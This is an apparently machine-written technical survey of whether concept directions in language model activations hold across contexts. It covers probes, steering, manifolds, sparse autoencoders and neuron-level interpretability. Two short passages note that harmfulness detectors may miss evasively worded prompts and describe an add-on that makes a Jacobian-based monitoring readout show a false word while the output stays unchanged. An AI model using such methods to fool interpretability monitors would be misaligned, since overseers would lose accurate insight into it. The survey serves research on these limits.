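# Whether directions found in language models correspond to global concepts

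## Directions, manifolds and what it means for a concept to be global

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*, and in many current models it has about 4,000 entries. Some properties of a text correspond to simple patterns in the activations. For example, activations for positive reviews lie, on average, to one side of activations for negative ones, and the line from one group to the other gives a direction. Researchers measure activations along such directions to detect a concept. They also add the directions to activations while the model writes, to see how the text changes.

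The idea behind this practice is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it. Every direction is derived from a particular set of prompts, so it remains open whether the direction represents the concept wherever the concept can occur or only describes how activations vary near those prompts.

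### Reading a direction and applying it

As a two-entry example, let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To read the direction, a researcher projects the activation onto it by multiplying entry by entry and adding the results: v·h = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To apply the direction, which is called *steering*, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 5, the activation becomes (5, 5), and the later layers use this new value.

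The projection onto v has now risen from 2 to 7, an increase of exactly α. Steering would produce the same increase for any activation and any vector of length 1, meaningful or not, so the increase is not evidence about the concept. That evidence has to come from the text the model then writes.

An activation depends on both its token and the text before that token, called the *context*. The word "bank" has one activation after "river" and another after "savings". Nearly every dispute about directions concerns what happens when the context changes.

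### Manifolds, tangents and Jacobians

All possible lists of a given length make up the *activation space*. Real text produces only some of them, and these form a shape. A *manifold* is a shape that looks flat up close but may curve at a larger scale. The surface of the Earth, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) defines the *activation manifold* as the part of activation space in which activations occur in practice.

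The *tangent space* at a point of a manifold is the flat space of directions in which one can move from that point while staying on the manifold to first order. On the Earth's surface, it is the horizontal plane at one's feet. A straight line in that plane stays close to the ground for the first few metres, but after 1,000 kilometres it is 78 kilometres up.

A *Jacobian* is a matrix that describes how a later quantity responds to small changes in an activation. Suppose a later layer computes the product xy from the activation (x, y). At (1, 3), a small increase in x raises the product three times as much as the same increase in y, so the Jacobian there is the row (3, 1). At (3, 1), it is (1, 3). If the layer instead computed a weighted sum such as 3x + y, the Jacobian would be (3, 1) everywhere, so measuring it at one point would be enough to know it for the whole space.

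Suppose the days of the week lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, where weekday activations lie in order around a loop. A researcher who wants a direction for "later in the week" and finds one at Monday gets the tangent there, (0, 1), which points towards Tuesday.

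| Day | Angle | Position | Projection onto Monday's tangent | Cosine between the day's own tangent and Monday's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.43 | −0.90 |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.97 | −0.22 |
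| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.78 | 0.62 |

A step of length 1 from Monday along this tangent ends at (1, 1). That point is off the circle, 1.41 from the centre, but its angle is 45°, close to Tuesday's. The same step from Thursday ends 1.69 from the centre at an angle of 122°, which is nearer to Wednesday than to Thursday. So the vector that moves Monday later in the week moves Thursday earlier, as the cosine of −0.90 in the table implies. The tangent also fails as a way to read off the day, because the projection onto it rises until Wednesday and then drops, putting Thursday below Tuesday.

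Taking a shorter step helps with only one of these two problems. It keeps the result close to the circle, and a step of 0.1 from Monday ends only 0.005 outside it. But at Thursday the direction points backwards, however short the step.

The Jacobian shows the same pattern. If the later layers compute the angle, the Jacobian at each day's point on the circle is the tangent there. For a step of 1 along Monday's tangent, it predicts an advance of 57° at Monday (the true figure is 45°) and a retreat of 52° at Thursday (the true figure is 32°). Both predictions have the right sign but are too large. Someone who computed the Jacobian only at Monday would not learn from it that the same step moves Thursday backward.

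If the strength of a concept runs along a straight ray of points ac, with c a fixed vector and a any positive number, the tangent is c at every point, and a step along c leads to another point on the ray. A point on the ray therefore lies in its own tangent space, whereas a point on a circle has no component along its tangent (for Monday, (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0). Mackey and colleagues used this difference as a test on a small network that had learned both a circular task, addition modulo 53, and a straight one, the reconstruction of short lists of numbers. When they kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network could still reconstruct the lists, but its performance on addition fell to chance.

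### The two demands on a global direction

A *global concept direction* is a single direction that meets two conditions in every context where the concept can apply. For *reading*, the projection must be higher when the concept is present, with one threshold for all contexts. For *acting*, adding the direction must move the text towards the concept. The term comes from a study of an early Google language model, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The paper described a global concept as one that grows more prevalent along a line "starting from any point", and tested only reading.

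Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe (a direction used for reading) and a steering vector (one used for acting) are different objects, although a computer stores both as the same kind of list. A steering vector is a displacement between activations, while a probe is a rule that turns an activation into a score. Suppose both are the list (1, 1), and we change units so that the first entry of every activation becomes ten times as large, adjusting the next layer's weights to match. The displacement becomes (10, 1), but the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores as before. The two lists were identical and now have a cosine of 0.20, even though the model computes exactly what it did before. Whether a probe and a steering vector "point the same way" therefore depends on how we choose to measure angles.

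In practice, noise makes the best direction for reading a concept differ from the change the concept makes to the activation. Suppose a concept raises the first entry of an activation by 1 and leaves the second alone, while some large unrelated variation adds equally to both. The best direction for reading the concept is (1, −1), up to length, because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. This direction uses the second entry even though the concept doesn't affect it. The difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, is (1, 0). It matches the concept's effect exactly but reads the concept poorly, because the noise in the first entry is much larger than that effect.

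Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap between the best directions for probing and for steering in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions from a noise-corrected probe to the plain difference in means and compared them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, a random example with the concept outscored a random example without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time along the best probe, but only 60 to 89 per cent along the difference in means. When used to steer towards true answers, however, the best probe shifted the margin between the true answer and the best false one only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

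A direction can also be good for reading a concept and have almost no effect on the behaviour one would expect it to govern. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) drew on a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, that separated "settled" from "on paper". It also separated them in new prompts written by another model. They then steered along this direction while the model chose wagers. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose slightly whether they pushed forwards or backwards. But when they asked the model to label situations as settled or not, a strong push raised the share of "settled" answers from 14 to about 20 per cent. Whether steering has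 an effect therefore also depends on the behaviour measured, and a direction that slightly changes how a model labels a situation may not change its choices.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such cases. It used a sparse autoencoder (a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary) to split a truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. The features closest to the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with the features that mattered most to the model's output. Removing features from the overlap flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for removing an equal number that belonged to the probe alone.

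Some directions meet both demands over a wide range. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a direction that distinguishes the language of a text also changes the language a model writes in, across several model families. But removing the direction did not completely erase the language, which suggests that the models also carry the same information elsewhere.

### How far a claim extends

A direction can be used to read a concept or to act on it, and either use can hold over a narrow or wide range of activations. The narrowest claim is that a small push along v, at one token in one prompt, makes words related to the concept more likely. A Jacobian supports only a claim this narrow. This limit matters because *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that in early layers the most effective directions for the same concept in different contexts are nearly at right angles.

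A claim about a region covers a neighbourhood of similar activations. In the toy case, for example, the tangent at Monday works tolerably well from Sunday to Tuesday. A claim about a dataset covers the contexts in one collection of text, which may span several regions or fall within one. To call a direction global is to make a claim about all contexts.

Readers of this research can easily miss the step from finding a concept in one dataset to claiming that it holds in all contexts. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron of BERT, number 221 in the last layer. In a collection of Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they opened with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of bags and coats. Someone who looked at only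 one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that did not fit the other two.

They then counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron. In each of four datasets, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of word–neuron pairs, but only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four. That 1.9 per cent is still far more than expected by chance, so some directions did carry over between datasets. But single words are a crude proxy for concepts, and nobody had picked these neurons to represent anything, so the figures are weak evidence about whether a carefully chosen direction would carry over.

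Older work on word vectors shows a similar drop. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a set of vectors for single words, solved 75 per cent of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" on one test, but under 30 per cent on a larger one. They conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset.

"All contexts" is also the widest range over which it makes sense to ask whether a direction holds, because most of activation space contains no activations. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated that activations in six small models vary in about 20 dimensions at most, inside spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The exact number is not very reliable. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual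 estimators fall far short of the true dimension when it is high, and that their estimates rise from layer to layer where the true dimension cannot.

The emptiness does not depend on those estimates. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce, since there are only countably many prompts and the activation space is continuous. The theorem allows a steered activation to be very close to one that a prompt produces. In their experiments, however, even the closest prompts they could construct produced activations clearly separated from the steered ones, and did not reproduce the steered behaviour.

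The demand on reading applies only to activations that some text produces, because elsewhere there is no text for the concept to be present in or absent from. Acting is more awkward because it starts from those activations but nearly always ends at points the model has never reached. How the network responds there is a separate fact about it, and strong steering tends to work badly. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a trade-off in which larger steering strengths bring out more of the concept but risk leaving the manifold and garbling the text.

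### Three views, and what hangs on them

Researchers hold three main views of how activation space represents concepts. In the linear view, each concept has one direction that is the same in every context, and an activation is a sum of a few such vectors. In the geometric view, concepts occupy curved shapes, such as the circle of weekdays, or separate regions that each have "their own low-rank geometry", and a direction is valid only locally. In the mixed view, each concept has a shared direction that carries over between contexts, plus a separate part for each kind of context. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) develops the mixed view into a method.

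How far a monitor's good test score can be trusted depends on which of these views is right. If harmfulness has a global direction, a detector fitted to plainly worded harmful requests should also catch the same requests written as role-play. If the direction is specific to the dataset, the detector may miss the prompts people write to evade it. Steering carries the risk seen with the weekday circle, where a push that helps in the tested contexts does the reverse in others.

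Monitoring tools that depend on how a network responds off the manifold can also mislead, because those responses can change while the model's text stays the same. Mackey and colleagues demonstrated this on the J-lens, a tool that uses Jacobians averaged over many contexts to translate activations into words. They trained a small add-on to LLaMA-3.2 3B and gave the model a sentence about fruit flies and a banana. With the add-on, "toaster" ranked first in the J-lens readout and "banana" dropped to 83rd, while the model's most likely continuation stayed word for word the same.

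## The case that each concept is one direction everywhere

Written as an equation, the linear view is that an activation h is a sum

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … = Σ aⱼcⱼ,

where each cⱼ is a fixed vector for one concept and aⱼ is the strength of that concept in the current context. Only the strengths change from one context to another. Nearly all of them are zero at any moment, and the concept vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a version by Chris Olah of Anthropic with two parts: a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, and it marks a stronger or more certain concept with a longer multiple of the same vector.

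If the equation is true, adding αcⱼ to h raises aⱼ by α and leaves every other strength unchanged, whatever the text. Projecting h onto cⱼ gives aⱼ plus some interference from the other active concepts. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 100 other concepts active at strength 1 add interference of about 0.16, and a strength of 1 is still easy to tell from 0. With 100,000 active at once, the interference would be about 4.9, which is too large to tell the two apart. The hypothesis therefore requires few concepts to be active at once. Under that condition, a model can hold many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

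The equation specifies what an activation contains, but not whether later layers respond to aⱼ in the same way in every context.

### How many concepts the claim covers

The survey by Lee and colleagues adopts Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some of them are. Circular features, such as the one for weekdays, count against the strong version as worded, so the version still worth defending is that nearly all features are directions. Finding a concept that is not a direction doesn't refute the weak version, because that version requires only some features to be directions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims.

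One of the best arguments for the linear view is that a concept that seems to lack a single direction may just have been described badly. Lee and colleagues recount how Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time when they had to tell black discs from white ones, but 99 per cent of the time when they had to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. A black disc belongs to the player about to move on black's turns and to the opponent on white's, so a "black" direction found on black's turns points the wrong way on white's. Describing discs by whose turn it is gives a direction that holds across varied board positions. However, the model was trained on only one kind of text, and nobody knows how often a similar redescription would work for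 a concept like honesty.

### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis its best-known formal version. They start from the last step of a language model, where the context x is represented by a vector λ, each word y has a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). They define a concept as something that can vary on its own, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman".

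The concept has a direction among the word vectors if all these differences, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), are positive multiples of one vector g. We can then use g to read the concept from λ, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), which equals a positive number times λ·g. That number may differ between word pairs, but g is the same for all pairs and contexts.

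Steering needs a second vector, s, which must raise the log-odds for the target concept without changing them for any concept that can vary independently of it. Suppose g is (1, 0) for female against male and (1, 1) for French against English. Adding (1, 0) to λ would raise the log-odds of a female word by 1, but also those of a French word by 1. Adding s = (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 and leaves those of a French word unchanged. The probe for gender, (1, 0), therefore differs from the steering vector, (1, −1), even in a model that is linear by construction.

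Park and colleagues connect the two vectors through what they call the causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and theirs is chosen so that independently variable concepts come out at right angles. They assume that learning whether a randomly drawn word is French tells one almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a formula that needs only the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary:

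⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′.

In the example, let the covariance matrix have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying the gender probe (1, 0) by this inverse gives the steering vector (1, −1). When the inverse is used to measure angles, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are at right angles. Measuring angles this way is one way to resolve the ambiguity described in the previous section. The argument doesn't fully determine the choice, because it leaves one free number per dimension, and the paper sets them all to 1 for convenience.

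Everything after the first assumption is algebra, so the empirical question is whether the word differences point in the same direction. In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found that they do for a range of concepts, including gender, plurality, translation and country–capital, according to the summary by Lee and colleagues. Differences for part–whole relations did not. The test covers many word pairs in one model, but it provides little evidence about varied contexts because word vectors do not depend on context.

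Many concepts also have no word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example and notes that a single pair may differ in several concepts at once. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park extended the formal version to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from the lexical database WordNet. The right angles in these results are weaker evidence than they look, because random vectors in spaces this large are nearly at right angles anyway, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same patterns "even at places they should not" occur.

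### Why training might produce sums

Park and colleagues take linear structure as given and work out what follows. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, ask where it could come from. In their model of text, a set of hidden concepts (tense, topic, sentiment and so on, each with a fixed list of possible values) generates both the context and the next word. They prove that a network trained to predict the next word ends up with

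f(x) ≈ A·[log p(zᵢ | x)] + b.

Here f(x) is the network's last vector for the context x, and the brackets hold the log-probability of every value of every concept zᵢ given that context. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts, and each column of A works as a concept vector.

Part of the argument is exact. For any word y and a reference word y₀, the difference in the network's log-probabilities is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), where g(y) is the output vector for y. If the network has 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 words with linearly independent difference vectors give enough equations to determine f(x). So f(x) is the same linear function of the network's log-odds between words in every context. The next step, from log-odds between words to log-probabilities of concepts, is approximate. For this step, Liu and colleagues assume that the context almost completely determines the hidden concepts,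 and that the concepts implied by one word differ only a little from those implied by another.

The theorem does not quite give one direction per concept. A yes-or-no concept has two columns in A, u for "yes" and w for "no", and contributes u·log p + w·log(1 − p). When p goes from 0.01 to 0.99, the contribution changes by about 4.6(u − w). But when p goes from 0.99 to 0.999, log p hardly changes and log(1 − p) falls by 2.3, so the contribution changes almost entirely along −w. The path is straight only if u and w are opposites. Also, a certain concept contributes log 1 = 0 while an excluded one contributes a large negative number, which is the reverse of the usual picture in which only a few active concepts contribute. Liu and colleagues therefore impose sparsity on the probabilities rather than their logarithms. They tested the resulting method on three families of models and a task spanning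 113 datasets, where it did better than sparse autoencoders. The datasets cover a wide range of text, but comparing extraction methods does not establish that any one vector keeps its meaning across all of it.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* adds that the training objective and gradient descent together push concepts towards linear representations, and push the directions of independent concepts towards right angles. The training data seems to matter too. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B the relation between subject and object was linear for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

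This theory does not match the experiments well. The proofs apply to the last layer, where the prediction is a dot product, but researchers who measure linearity find it most clearly in the middle layers, for example at layer 15 of 28, and several of the known non-linear shapes appear in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the theorems make global directions plausible in the layers where people steer, but do not predict them there.

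### Building a dictionary without labels

If activations are sums of concept vectors, it should be possible to recover the vectors from activations alone. Sparse autoencoders are the standard attempt. One common version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and store the activations h from one layer.
2. Compute strengths f = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc). The list f is much longer than h, often with tens of thousands of entries, and σ sets negative or small values to zero.
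3. Rebuild the activation as ĥ = b + Σ fⱼdⱼ, where each dⱼ is a dictionary direction of length 1.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the loss L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ, averaged over the stored activations. The first term punishes errors in rebuilding h and the second punishes using many directions strongly.
5. Show another language model the passages in which a direction has its highest strengths, and have it write a label.

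The penalty determines which directions training picks out. For example, if h = (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two directions rebuild h exactly, with a penalty of 2.8λ. A strength of 2 on the third direction also rebuilds h exactly, but with a penalty of only 2λ. If activations along (0.6, 0.8) are common, training will keep that direction in the dictionary.

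The method's best-known product is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge. But a sparse autoencoder cannot test the linear view, because it assumes by design that each dⱼ is the same for every token. Advocates of region models reject that assumption. Even if the training text covers a very wide range of contexts, a dictionary's success at rebuilding activations does not show that a direction means the same thing in all of them.

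### How fixed directions compare in use

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared directions from several methods in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of existing sparse autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that expressed each concept, and the supervised methods also used 72 that did not. The detection test included harder negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense. For steering, a judge model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, answering the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

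Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning. The difference in means was among the best detectors, and the sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection. This result is much stronger evidence against unsupervised dictionaries than against the idea of directions, since a difference in means is also one fixed vector. The difference in means worked on text, code and mathematics, a fair range of contexts, although the same language model wrote the concept examples for training and testing.

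The dictionaries steered poorly partly because researchers picked the wrong directions. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each direction on how well it describes the input that activates it and on how clearly it affects the output. Few directions scored high on both. When they discarded directions with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. Within a dictionary too, then, a label written from the input can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the direction does. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) instead builds the dictionary from groups of co-active neurons, and reports that its directions steer better than both sparse autoencoders and difference in means in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2.

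All steering comparisons of this kind depend on a choice of strength. Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for a third, unrelated one. These results contradict both of Olah's claims as general rules about how a network responds to added vectors. They are weaker evidence against the claim about activations that ordinary text produces, because Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way and a model might never produce such vectors itself.

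### Neurons as fixed directions

Each layer of a network has a block of units called neurons (the MLP). A neuron computes one number from the current activation, and the layer adds that number times a fixed vector to the activation. So a neuron's contribution already has the form aⱼcⱼ, where the context determines aⱼ, and cⱼ is a vector that can be read from the model's weights. It is still uncertain whether that vector has one meaning.

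For years most researchers thought that a single neuron did not correspond to a single concept. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are hard to interpret, which was a main reason for building dictionaries of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Each neuron has a positive and a negative side, or "pole", so the same vector may do one job when added and another when subtracted. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about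 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes, and offers it only as a rough guide. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", and regards this as one job that developed from a single origin. Someone stricter could count two jobs.

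In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron make it look like the BERT neuron whose apparent topic changed with the dataset, but its effect on the output is the same in both contexts.

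This supports fixed directions, but the 1 per cent figure covers only mixtures within a single case. A neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another and still pass that test. Shone and Dunlap also interpret the vectors with the J-lens, which applies the same averaged Jacobian in every context, so it always returns the same words for a given vector. Their interventions are better evidence because they don't have this stability built in. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off, and they also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neuron vectors steer about as well as trained methods, and that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

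The broadest test of meaning across contexts is Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The stronger evidence is that a model could use the description to write new passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some do have several.

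It is less clear whether few neurons are active at a time, as the equation requires. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons a model must keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. These are not counts of concepts, since several neurons may write the same one, but 286,000 is still a lot of terms for a sum that is supposed to have few. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects extra concepts to be packed into the activations that pass between layers and not among the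 neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

### A curved representation used along a line

The linear view can also hold when a model represents a concept along a curve, if the model uses only a straight part of it. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pick the larger of two numbers. The activations for numbers lie on a curved manifold. To find directions that control the answer, they copied components of activations from one prompt to another. When they copied from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied components carried the information that the first number was larger, so the model gave the first number in the new prompt.

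They could trace the computation step by step. At layer 13 the size of each number lies along one direction. A single attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second and the model adds the two, giving

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ turn a number into a strength. All this takes place in a plane within a space of 3,584 dimensions. Neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the partial results into one direction that stands for "the second is larger". Twelve neurons do much of the work: when the authors froze them, copying activations in the plane had far less effect. The same scheme extends to three numbers.

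This is close to what the additive equation describes, and it occurs in a middle layer of a real model, where the theorems do not apply. The test is narrow, covering one model, one task and one prompt template. Some of the directions came from a search method that is known to find shortcuts at times. The experiments show that the directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary. The size of a number also has no single direction. The first number lies along one direction at its own position and along another, v₁, after the attention head has copied it, so a vector found at one position would not automatically work at the other.

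If a line is enough for comparison, the rest of the curve needs another explanation. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) proposes that the model uses the line for operations that depend on order and the remaining dimensions to tell individual numbers apart. If so, a direction for size could be correct for every comparison and still help little in a task that requires recovering the exact number.

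## The case that concepts are curved surfaces or regions

The linear view gives each concept a fixed vector and lets only its strength vary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write a more general sum,

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …,

where mᵢ is a point on a small manifold that belongs to one concept, and fᵢ places that manifold in activation space. If the manifold is a ray, its term is a strength times a fixed vector, and the equation is the linear one again. If it is a circle, as in the weekday example, no fixed vector will do.

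Region models drop the sum over concepts and describe each activation by the neighbourhood it falls in.

### Circles for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known curved features, which are circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Two unrelated directions also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues first needed a test for when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like dog breeds with one direction each.

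The weekday circle fits neither description. In the toy version, a first coordinate of −0.90 leaves only two possible values for the second, and most days need both coordinates however the axes are rotated. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured the degree of each property. They computed how much information one coordinate gives about the other, using the rotation that minimizes it, and the largest share of points that fits into a thin band around a straight line.

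"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for shapes without choosing a concept beforehand. It grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes they formed. Days of the week and months lay in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. After intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the paper concluded that both models use them to add days to a weekday or months to a month.

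Curves also appear when a model counts characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku can break lines in fixed-width text, although it receives only tokens, not the page layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the model adds up token lengths to count the characters on the current line. The activations for these counts lie on low-dimensional curved manifolds, which attention heads "twist" as the model computes its prediction.

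A curve may suit this job because it can keep the counts further apart without extending further from the centre. If 100 counts are evenly spaced on a straight segment that reaches 1 unit either side of its centre, neighbours are 0.02 apart. On a circle of radius 1 they are 0.06 apart, and a curve that winds through more dimensions can separate them further. The extra spacing helps a model tell 41 characters from 42, but the model then has no single direction for "more characters".

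### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering along the curve should work better than steering across it. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this most fully, using Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer, which gave one mean activation, or centroid, for each day of the week. They kept the 64 dimensions in which the activations varied most and fitted a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) through the centroids in calendar order. They call this curve the activation manifold.

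They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to each of the seven days and to all other tokens combined. They took the square root of each probability, which makes ordinary distance a sensible way to compare distributions, and fitted a spline through the resulting points. The outputs also form a loop, because the model puts most of its probability on the right day and most of the rest on that day's neighbours.

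To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with a point on a path between the two centroids h₀ and h₁. The straight path is (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁, with t running from 0 to 1. The curved path interpolates position along the spline, so it never leaves the curve. They tried 50 points on each path and averaged over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed from each day to the next. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any day. On the toy circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, so it is not close to any day.

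The same procedure worked for months, letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curve with the straight line in three ways. First, they correlated distances between activations with distances along the output curve. Second, they added up how far the steered outputs strayed from the output curve, which should be a small amount if the outputs are natural. Third, they took a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely the path of those activations followed the activation curve.

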